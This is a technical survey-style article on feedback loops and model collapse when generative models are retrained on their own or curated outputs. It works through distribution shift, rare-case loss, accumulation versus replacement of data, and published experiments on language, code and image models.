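# Feedback loops and distribution shift when models train on curated, annotated or self-generated data

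## How a model's outputs return to its training data

A feedback loop in machine learning is a cycle in which a model's outputs or decisions affect the data that later train it or its successors. Text from a language model ends up on web pages, which developers collect to train the next language model. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if its scoring model approved their loans, so the model's decisions limit the repayment data available for retraining. Retraining on fresh data does not by itself make a loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) borrow a distinction from the theory of dynamical systems: the loop is closed if the model's decisions change what enters the dataset, while a system that gains the same new cases whatever the model decides is open, with memory.

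A round, or generation, is one full pass through the loop. Distribution shift is a change in how often different kinds of inputs, labels or outputs occur, either between two training rounds or between training and use. The loop carries this shift from one round to the next.

### Five steps of a monthly round

Suppose a food-delivery company retrains its customer-service assistant every month on its own logs. This example is invented, but similar assistants are in production. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another at Airbnb, where the model drafts replies and human support agents decide whether to send them.

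The round begins with incoming conversations, which are unevenly spread across categories. In an early snapshot of the Keeta logs, one kind of request made up 37.8% of conversations. The assistant can make the imbalance worse, because customers who get poor answers stop writing. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. As those speakers leave, the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for the non-native speakers who remain. To reduce the imbalance in its first training set, the Keeta team split the training budget equally among categories, and when a category had too few conversations to fill its share, the unused part went to the others. For example, if three categories have 600, 300 and 100 conversations and the training set has room for 600, this method takes 250, 250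 and 100, while sampling in proportion to traffic would take 360, 180 and 60.

Next, the language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. Suppose the model gives a stock apology a 70% probability and a specific explanation 30%, treating each reply as a single choice. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between them, so the apology comes out about 84% of the time. The replies in the log are therefore less varied than the trained model's original probabilities would produce.

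The next step is curation, which determines which candidate examples enter the training set. The Keeta team admitted only conversations in which a screening model found no problem, set the inconclusive ones aside, and dropped any conversation above 16,384 tokens instead of truncating it. These rules are reasonable, but the length rule probably also makes hard cases rarer, since very long conversations are probably harder than average. At Airbnb, a language model filtered out 14.3% of the examples for training the document-search components and 34.5% of those for training the reply generator.

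A person or a model must also label or rate what remains. Airbnb's agents compare two drafts, record whether they adopted one and why, score the documents behind the draft, and flag missing knowledge. A human expert and a language model then look for conflicts between these annotations and what the agent did. If the company instead treated the assistant's own answer as correct, that answer would be a pseudo-label, and the model would train on its mistakes as if they were correct. Jiang and colleagues use an outside model to find and diagnose failures because they expect a model that diagnoses itself to reinforce its own errors.

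Finally, the company trains the next model, either from scratch or from last month's version, and with or without the older data. Zhao and colleagues recommend continuing to train the previous version on a mix of old and new annotations. The new model then goes live, and next month's logs record its behaviour.

### Inputs, labels and the relation between them

Distribution shifts are usually named according to which probability changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes each as a change to one factor of the joint distribution P(x, y) while the other factor stays fixed. Here x is an input, such as a customer's message, and y is its label, such as the right action.

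In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose 60% of a company's messages concern late deliveries and 40% concern missing items. If 10% of the late-delivery messages and 30% of the missing-item messages need a human, then 18% of all messages do. If the mix moves to 80% and 20%, the overall figure falls to 14%, although the rate for each kind of complaint is unchanged. Staffing based on the old overall rate would then be wrong, but a model that had learned the rate for each kind would still be accurate.

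Label shift is a change in the label frequencies, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose 2% of refund claims are fraudulent, and the phrase "never arrived" appears in half of the fraudulent claims and a tenth of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a claim with that phrase has about a 9% chance of being fraudulent. If fraud rises to 8% of claims but the wording of each kind of claim doesn't change, that chance rises to about 30%. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

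Concept shift changes P(y | x). The company used to compensate orders more than 30 minutes late and now compensates only those more than 45 minutes late. Of 100 orders that were more than 30 minutes late, 40 were no more than 45 minutes late. A model that was right on all 100 under the old policy is now right on only 60 of the same orders. The logged answers for the other 40 are now wrong, which is why the Keeta team stores each failure with the policy in force when it happened.

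The loop can produce these shifts without any outside change. In the textbook's example, a lender notices that people in Oxford shoes repay more often than people in sneakers and starts lending by footwear. Applicants catch on and soon everyone wears Oxfords, which shifts the input distribution and destroys the link between shoes and repayment. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and so makes the eventual label more likely to match the prediction.

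### What training does to a model

Developers usually build a language model in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. It trains the model to predict each next token by raising the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training after pre-training into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on people's comparisons, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

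In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward may come from a check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because the model trains on its own outputs, this creates a fast feedback loop within a single training run.

Two quantities recur in the mathematics. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), in bits. Two replies at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit; at 90% and 10% it is 0.47 bits. Falling entropy from round to round means less varied output. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution Q stands in for another, P:

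KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is zero only when the distributions P and Q are identical, and its value depends on their order. If P is 50/50 and Q is 90/10, it is 0.74 bits, but swapping them gives 0.53 bits. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P contains, so it is sensitive to the complete loss of rare cases in the tail of P. Pre-training amounts to reducing the KL divergence from the training data to the model, so a model with enough data and capacity ends up reproducing whatever mixture its developers supply.

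Developers also use KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, they commonly maximise the average reward minus β times KL(new model ‖ starting model). A smaller β lets the new model move further from the starting model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) recall in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. If two replies are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better reply's probability rises from 50% to 73% at β = 1, and to 98% at β = 0.25.

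### Real data, synthetic data and the general update

Real data come from the process the model should learn, and no model in the loop produced them. Synthetic data come wholly or mainly from a model. In the support log, customers' messages and replies written by staff are real, while the assistant's replies are synthetic. A draft by the assistant that a staff member sent almost unchanged is also synthetic, though the log may record it under the staff member's name. The synthetic fraction α is the model-generated share of the data added in a round. It can jump without anyone intending it. Jiang and colleagues point out that once a company retires the older system its assistant learned from, that system's logs stop, and new experience can come only from the replacement.

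The general update takes one line. Let d(x) be the probability of x in real data and pₜ(x) its probability under the model at round t. Let sₜ(x) be the selection factor, the chance that curation keeps x divided by the average chance over all the model's outputs. Then

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − α) d(x) + α sₜ(x) pₜ(x).

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive this form for users who pick one of several candidates. They write η instead of α. Ferbach and colleagues use λ for the ratio of synthetic to real data, so their λ = 1 means α = 0.5.

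Suppose 40% of staff replies explain what went wrong and 60% only apologise, while the assistant explains in 20% of its replies and apologises in the rest. Raters keep 90% of the assistant's apologies and 45% of its explanations, perhaps because explanations take longer to check. The average keeping rate is 81%, so the selection factors are 1.11 for apologies and 0.56 for explanations, and explanations fall to 11% of the selected output. With α = 0.75, the next model explains in 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 11% ≈ 18% of replies. Without selection, the staff replies would have raised the rate from 20% to 25%, so in this case the raters' choices more than cancel the effect of the real data.

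If curation keeps everything at the same rate, sₜ(x) is 1 and the gap between model and real data is multiplied by α in each round, so it shrinks unless α = 1. The equation is optimistic because it assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture perfectly. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the data mixture separately from the fitting step, where finite samples and imperfect fitting introduce errors. These errors can build up into model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy or diversity under repeated training on model-generated data.

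It also matters what happens to last month's data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare two regimes. To replace is to discard the earlier data in each round, and the update above describes that case. To accumulate is to keep them and add the new batch. Write bₜ(x) for the right-hand side of the update, the batch that round t adds. With batches of equal size and a first batch that is entirely real, accumulation gives

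pₜ₊₁(x) = [d(x) + b₀(x) + … + bₜ(x)] / (t + 2).

Suppose the company starts with 10,000 staff replies and collects 10,000 more replies each month at α = 0.8. If each month's replies replace the old ones, every later training set is 20% real. If they are added to the old ones, the set is 60% real after one month and 26% after twelve, and approaches 20% in the long run. At α = 1, replacement removes all real data at the first step, while accumulation dilutes the original 10,000 replies but keeps them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also examine an intermediate case, in which a purely synthetic set replaces the old one each round but is as large as the accumulated set would be. This separates the effect of keeping real data from that of having more data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many prominent papers on collapse assume full replacement, which in their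 view no leading developer practises.

### Loops by design and by accident

Some developers build the loop on purpose through self-training, in which a model labels or generates examples and then trains on them. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, list other deliberate uses of synthetic data, such as distillation and the creation of artificial health records where privacy rules block access to real ones. In distillation, a small student model trains on a large teacher's outputs. This forms a loop only when the student's text reaches the web and enters the teacher's next training set.

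This return through the web is inadvertent. Developers scrape text and images without knowing what share came from models (a later section covers estimates of that share), and the outputs of many models are mixed together. Developers therefore cannot set α, and they did not choose the selection factor either. For instance, users of the image generator Midjourney get four pictures per prompt and enlarge the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset, as Ferbach and colleagues describe, gathered only the enlarged pictures, so any model trained on it learns those users' preferences.

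Either kind of loop can be good or bad. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can reinforce biases, leave them unchanged or reduce them, and *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes retraining that makes a model both more useful and more biased. The judgment depends on the measure, and researchers use different ones. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers.

Selecting which of a model's replies to train on can raise or lower the share that are correct. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time. A check that keeps 90% of its correct replies and 30% of its wrong ones leaves a set that is 87.5% correct, and the next model can improve on the last by training on it. A rater who prefers confident wording might instead keep 60% of the correct replies and 80% of the wrong ones, which leaves a set that is about 64% correct, below the assistant's original 70%.

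## Why repeated resampling loses rare cases

Suppose the food-delivery company trains each month's assistant only on the previous one's output, so that α = 1. Without selection, the general update reduces to pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x), so the distribution would stay the same if the training set were infinite. In a finite training set, the frequencies differ by chance from those of the model that produced it, and the next model learns the changed frequencies. Keeping the earlier data limits this drift, but under pure replacement nothing moves the frequencies back toward their original values.

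### Counting the draws

Suppose 1% of the assistant's replies explain how to report an allergic reaction, and the next model trains on 100 replies. Each draw misses the allergy reply with probability 0.99, so all 100 draws miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training set then gives that reply zero probability, and no later round can bring it back. A larger training set is less likely to miss this reply, but it can still miss rarer ones. A reply with frequency q is missing from a set of n draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nq), so a one-in-10,000 reply has the same 37% chance of being missing from a set of 10,000.

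If only one copy of the allergy reply survives a round, the reply has the same 37% chance of being lost in the next. The chance that it is lost rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Its average frequency over many runs of the loop stays at 1%, because in a few runs it becomes more common by chance.

Repeated resampling eventually leaves only one reply. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, treat the loop as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain stops changing only when all the examples are identical, and it reaches such a state with probability 1. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency, so if allergy advice made up 1% of the original replies, the assistant would end up giving only allergy advice in one run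 out of a hundred.

Overall diversity shrinks much more slowly than the list of rare items. A convenient measure is 1 − Σp², the probability that two independent replies from the same model differ. Drawing two replies from the new model amounts to picking two of its n training examples, with replacement. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same example and the replies match. Otherwise they land on two examples that the old model generated independently, and those differ with the old probability. Therefore

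E[1 − Σpₜ₊₁²] = (1 − 1/n) (1 − Σpₜ²).

Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. With n = 100, expected diversity halves in about 69 rounds. The table shows results for an assistant that starts with 100 equally common replies and trains on 100 examples per round.

| Round | Expected number of different replies left | Expected diversity, 1 − Σp² |
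|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 47 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.90 |

### Fitting a bell curve

The counting model treats every reply as unrelated to every other. A Gaussian, or bell curve, summarises a quantity such as reply length by a mean and a variance, and it narrows at the same rate. Maximum likelihood picks the mean and variance that make the data most probable. These are the sample mean x̄ and the average squared deviation from x̄. The sample mean lies closer to its own sample than the true mean μ does:

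Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

On the right-hand side, the first term averages nσ² and the second σ². The left-hand side therefore averages (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance of σ²(1 − 1/n). The next round starts from this smaller value, so after t rounds the expected variance is

σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With 100 examples per round, 90% of the variance remains on average after ten rounds, 37% after a hundred and less than 1% after five hundred. Meanwhile, the mean drifts randomly. After t rounds of n examples, its variance across runs is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ], which exactly equals the average variance the model has lost. In the long run, the model's distribution narrows to a spike at a random location.

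The standard correction for this shrinkage is to divide by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round, but the loop still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and a product of such factors usually shrinks. If the factor were either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one rise and one fall would leave 75% of the variance, and ten of each would leave less than 6%. The average across runs stays at σ² because a few runs have many rises. With 100 Gaussian examples the factor varies much less, but the variance in a typical run still falls by about 1% per round.

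Shumailov and colleagues prove that when the sample size is fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even with the corrected estimate. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, finds that the variance avoids this collapse exactly when the sum of 1/n over all rounds is finite, where n is the sample size in each round. Doubling the sample every round meets this condition, but enlarging it by the same amount every round does not.

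Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Ott qualifies the result by proving that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every run, so a small number of extreme runs account for the growth in the average. In a typical run, the distribution ends as a narrow spike.

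### Three sources of error and two stages of collapse

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss from finite samples statistical approximation error and regard it as the main cause of collapse. They also describe functional expressivity error, which arises when the model class is too limited to represent the data. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two well-separated clusters of equal size peaks in the empty space between them. A third error, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, such as the optimiser's biases or the choice of objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

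These errors can offset or compound one another. A more flexible model can follow the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit the noise in its sample. Unlike the counting model, neural networks give some probability to sentences they have never seen, so a lost reply could come back. But the same generalisation also produces sentences that should never occur, and the next model learns those as if they were real data.

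The paper divides collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. The early stage is easy to miss. In the table above, 84 of the 100 original replies have disappeared after ten rounds, yet two replies picked at random still differ nine times out of ten. Some researchers would not call the early stage "collapse".

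The best-known language-model test of the loop is now mainly of historical interest. Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 2022 Meta model whose 125 million parameters are tiny by current standards. Fine-tuning it on real text from wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

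The researchers then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran each version of the experiment five times. When they used no original data and made five passes through the training data per generation, perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each generation and made ten passes, they found only minor degradation. The real data probably explains most of this difference, but the number of passes also differed.

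Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, as expected from the loss of the tail. They also produced sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. To check whether repetitive phrasing caused the collapse, the researchers penalised repetition. This doubled perplexity and left the models at least as prone to collapse.

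This experiment does not isolate the effect of finite samples, because the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Beam search discards improbable text no matter how large the dataset is.

### Sampling for quality

Most developers sample in ways that favor probable outputs, and a loop compounds this bias. At temperature τ, a model draws output x with probability proportional to p(x)^(1/τ). If each new model matches the distribution of those outputs exactly, the exponent on the original p(x) after t rounds is 1/τᵗ. In the earlier example, one round at a temperature of 0.5 raised the stock apology's share from 70% to 84%. A second round raises it to 97% and a third to 99.9%. At a milder temperature of 0.9, a reply that starts at 1%, against a single alternative at 99%, falls to about two in a million after ten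 rounds, even without sampling noise.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of preference on image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Model Autophagy Disorder). They express its strength as a number λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 1 is ordinary sampling and λ = 0 yields only the most typical outputs. For a Gaussian, λ multiplies the variance before each draw. At λ = 0.7, five rounds would remove about 83% of the variance, while finite sampling with 100 examples typically removes about 5% in five rounds.

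For each generation, the team trained a new model from scratch on only synthetic images. One series used StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces. The other used a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, on handwritten digits. The researchers measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly how much of the real images' variety the generated ones cover.

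With ordinary sampling, precision and recall both fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When the team favoured typical images, with λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose but recall fell faster than before. In a longer run at λ = 0.8, the digits still looked realistic after ten generations, but there was essentially only one version of each. Looking at individual images would not have revealed the loss of variety in these models.

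Alemohammad and colleagues also measured an overall distance between the real and generated images, which increased whether or not they sampled for quality. Sampling for quality therefore changed the kind of damage but did not keep the models close to the real data.

### How a missing tail flattens the scaling curve

Rare cases also matter because they provide much of the benefit of a larger dataset. A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows how this law changes when the training data lack rare cases.

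One simple model is a learner that memorises the answer to every item it has seen and fails on all others. The i-th most common item occurs with probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law. After T real examples, the learner has typically seen the items up to about rank T^(1/β). The items beyond rank k have a total probability of about k^(−(β−1)), and substituting k = T^(1/β) gives an error of about T^(−(1−1/β)). For β = 1.5, the error falls as T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves it.

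Now suppose that the examples come from a model that never produces anything beyond rank k. The error becomes

error ≈ T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term does not depend on T. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the curve flattens at an error of about 3% once T reaches k^β, or about 32,000 examples. Further examples from the same model then barely reduce the error, because none of them contains the missing items.

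Such a cut-off can be deliberate, as in top-p sampling, where the model draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. It can also result from the generating model's finite training set. If that model was trained on T₀ examples, its cut-off lies near rank T₀^(1/β), so the curve flattens when the synthetic set becomes about as large as the real set used to train the generating model. In a longer chain, each generation adds another term of the same size, so the error floor rises in proportion to the number of generations.

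Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 makes rare items rarer but does not remove them. It changes the exponent of the item frequencies from β to β/τ, and the error then falls with the number of training examples T as T^(−τ(1−1/β)). At β = 1.5 and τ = 0.9, the scaling exponent drops from 0.33 to 0.30, so more data still reduce the error, but more slowly.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions on two real networks. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text. To make the synthetic sets, they gave the model the first 96 tokens of each passage and had it generate the last 32, with top-p and temperature both at 0.9. The first synthetic generation was still useful for training, but less than the real text, and the second was much less useful than the first.

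The other network learned to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The probability that a random pair has a greatest common divisor of k is proportional to 1/k², so large divisors are naturally rare. A network trained on real examples learned new divisors in bursts as its data grew, while one trained on another network's answers never learned some of them. The flat part of a scaling curve can therefore correspond to specific abilities that a model fails to learn.

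### Code models and forecasts of rare-case loss

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran the loop on four code-writing models released in 2023 and 2024, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 of those programs for 3,000 steps. The table shows the results without any review of the programs. Each figure is the probability that a single attempt at a programming problem passes all its tests, estimated from 200 attempts per problem. The problems come from two sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

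| Model | HumanEval+, start | HumanEval+, round 5 | MBPP+, start | MBPP+, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 29.4% | 1.9% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 49.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 58.2% | 8.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 21.4% |

All four models got much worse. Qwen2.5-Coder began with the best scores on both sets but finished with the worst score on HumanEval+. By the fifth round, only 33.4% of the programs in its training set ran successfully. The researchers also tried several filters, but every filtered model they tested still finished below its starting score.

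These results measure correctness, so they are weak evidence about the loss of rare cases. A model's score can fall because it copies its own bugs, even if it still produces as many kinds of program as before. With 5,000 examples, the diversity formula predicts that finite sampling alone would reduce diversity by only 0.1% over five rounds, and the observed decline is far faster. Song and colleagues also caution that the ranking of the filters changed across models and tests, and that their robustness checks used a single random seed.

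The loss of rare cases is harder to measure, because it varies by chance from run to run. The direct method is to run the whole loop hundreds of times at every setting. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) use a method that takes less compute. They calculate the exact probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set, much as in the allergy example. They then train many separate models for one generation each, on sets with known numbers of rare examples, and record how often those models produce the rare case. They chain the two steps together to forecast six rounds.

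Their loop used 128 examples per round, including some fresh real data, so it was milder than one that trains only on the model's own output. The experiment tested whether the model kept producing the core of a rare group, meaning its most typical members. A run failed if, after six rounds, the core's share of the model's output was less than half its share of the real data.

The researchers fixed their forecasts in advance, then compared them with complete runs of the loop. For nine of ten kinds of generative model, trained on points in a plane, the predicted failure rates were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. That model produced more outliers with each round, and measurements from a single generation could not capture this buildup. Shortening the sampling process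 removed most of the outliers and cut the error to 4.9 points.

The same study also used small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one, at 20%. In one comparison, 72 of the 128 training images in each round were new real images. The core of the bag class failed in 8.9% of runs, compared with a forecast of 10.9%. When the researchers added noise to the synthetic images' internal codes before reusing them, the failure rate rose to 35.4%, compared with a forecast of 34.6%.

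With that noise, the most typical bags fell to 57% of their original share after six rounds, compared with 82% without it. Yet a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. The noise had pushed some T-shirt images into the bag class and moved typical bags towards its edge, so the count of bags held steady even as typical bags became rarer.

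## How much real data keeps the loop stable

Keeping the old data or adding new real data can limit the drift that pure replacement causes. How much real data the loop needs depends mainly on the kind of error in the synthetic examples, and much of the disagreement among researchers comes from different assumptions about that error.

### Replacing and accumulating in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two regimes in linear regression, where the errors have exact formulas. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features, and the true labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model fits T real examples. Every later round reuses the same T inputs, labeled with the current model's predictions plus fresh noise.

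The first model has an expected squared error of v = σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under replacement, each new model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new, independent error. The variances add, so the expected squared error after n rounds is nv.

Under accumulation, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches, because every batch has the same inputs. Suppose the first k batches together give the weights wₖ. The model with those weights labels the next batch, so that batch on its own gives wₖ + u, where u is the new error. The average over all k + 1 batches is

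(k wₖ + wₖ + u) / (k + 1) = wₖ + u / (k + 1).

The new error enters with a weight of only 1/(k + 1) and adds v/(k + 1)² to the squared error. The total after n rounds is

v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6) v ≈ 1.64v.

In the intermediate regime, where the purely synthetic set grows each round, round k adds v/k to the error. The total error therefore grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

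| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but the thousandth model is still worse than the first because the original T examples are the only source of information about the true weights. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the result to exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. Its analysis fixes the number of rounds and lets the batches grow.

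Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran the loop on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, training a newly initialised model in each round. The original data were TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They count as real data here because no model in the loop wrote them. For the smallest model, the loss on held-out stories (the logarithm of perplexity) began at 1.82. By the fourth model it had risen to 2.39 under replacement and 2.18 with the growing synthetic set, but had fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. With a sampling temperature of 0.3, the loss reached 5.82 under replacement but was 1.75 under accumulation.

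Each model made one pass through its data, so a larger pool also meant more training steps. The small improvement under accumulation therefore does not show that the model learned anything from the synthetic stories. The growing synthetic set is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that the stability came from keeping the original stories.

The results for image models were less clear. The team trained variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short code and rebuild it, on photographs of faces. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data in each round, the model ended up generating essentially one face. When the data accumulated instead, error still rose, but more slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated faces. For a diffusion model of molecular shapes, the loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. The linear theory predicts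 that error levels off under accumulation, so sampling noise alone probably does not explain why it kept rising for faces.

### How quickly the real share can fall

Web data usually include some new human writing in every round, mixed with text from models. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for a Gaussian model. Every round adds a batch to the pool, and a fraction α of each batch is synthetic. The next model's mean and covariance are fitted to the whole pool, without labels showing which examples are real.

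Their condition follows from the average error in the mean. Call the current error e, and let ω be the new batch's share of the enlarged pool. The synthetic examples are centred on the current model, so on average they carry the error e, while the real examples carry none. The new average error is therefore

(1 − ω) e + ω α e = [1 − (1 − α) ω] e.

Each round removes a fraction (1 − α)ω of the old error, where 1 − α is the share of real data in the batch and ω is the batch's weight in the pool. This error goes to zero exactly when the sum of these fractions over all rounds is infinite. Each round also adds sampling noise, but when data accumulate, the total noise is finite and later real data shrink it too. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution converge to the truth exactly when the same condition holds.

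With equal batches, ω is about 1/t at round t. Any fixed share of real data passes the test, even 1%, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. A share that falls as 1/ln t also passes, because the sum of 1/(t ln t) grows without bound too, though extremely slowly, like ln ln t. A share that falls as t^(−0.1) fails, because the sum of 1/t^1.1 converges to about 10.6.

This distinction applies only to an infinite number of rounds. The failing schedule's real share, t^(−0.1), stays above the passing schedule's, 1/ln t, until about round 3 × 10¹⁵, so the failing schedule supplies more real data for any realistic number of rounds. If the first batch is real and all batches are the same size, the failing schedule's squared error after a million rounds is more than a hundred times smaller than the passing schedule's. The failing schedule's error never reaches zero, but its limit is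 less than a millionth of the first model's error. Faster declines in the real share matter more, since shares of 1/t and 1/√t left errors that levelled off well above zero in Turgeman and Tirer's simulations.

The speed of convergence matters more in practice. For a fixed α, the squared error inherited from early rounds shrinks as t^(−2(1−α)), while ordinary sampling noise averages out as 1/t. The slower of the two determines the overall rate, and they are equal at α = 0.5. When α is below 0.5, synthetic data multiply the squared error by a constant. At α = 0.25, the long-run squared error is twice that of a pool of the same size made only of real examples. When α is above 0.5, the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. Halving the squared error takes four times as much data at α = 0.75, 32 times at α = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ times at α = 0.99. Turgeman and Tirer prove these rates for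 the mean, and their simulations show the same pattern for the covariance.

They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They first trained a diffusion model on 5,000 real images, then added 5,000 images in each of eight further rounds at a fixed α. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. The first model scored 33.8.

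| Synthetic fraction α | Final FID | FID after training only on the real images in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

As the theory predicts, every loop that received new real images improved on the first model, and the loop without them got worse. Identifying and discarding the synthetic images would have helped much more at α = 0.75 than at α = 0.25. But the model at α = 0.75 stopped improving partway through, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible. The experiment also used a single random seed, and from the fourth round, training at α = 0.75 continued from the previous round's model, while the other loops trained from scratch.

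### Loops with a fixed training budget

Training on everything collected so far takes more compute each round, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample from the pool. Performance declined slowly, whereas it collapsed quickly when each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data. Estimating a Gaussian mean illustrates why. If every batch after the first is synthetic, sampling from the pool adds noise each round, but each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so its noise matters less. The squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's, compared with 1.64 times when each model trains on the whole pool.

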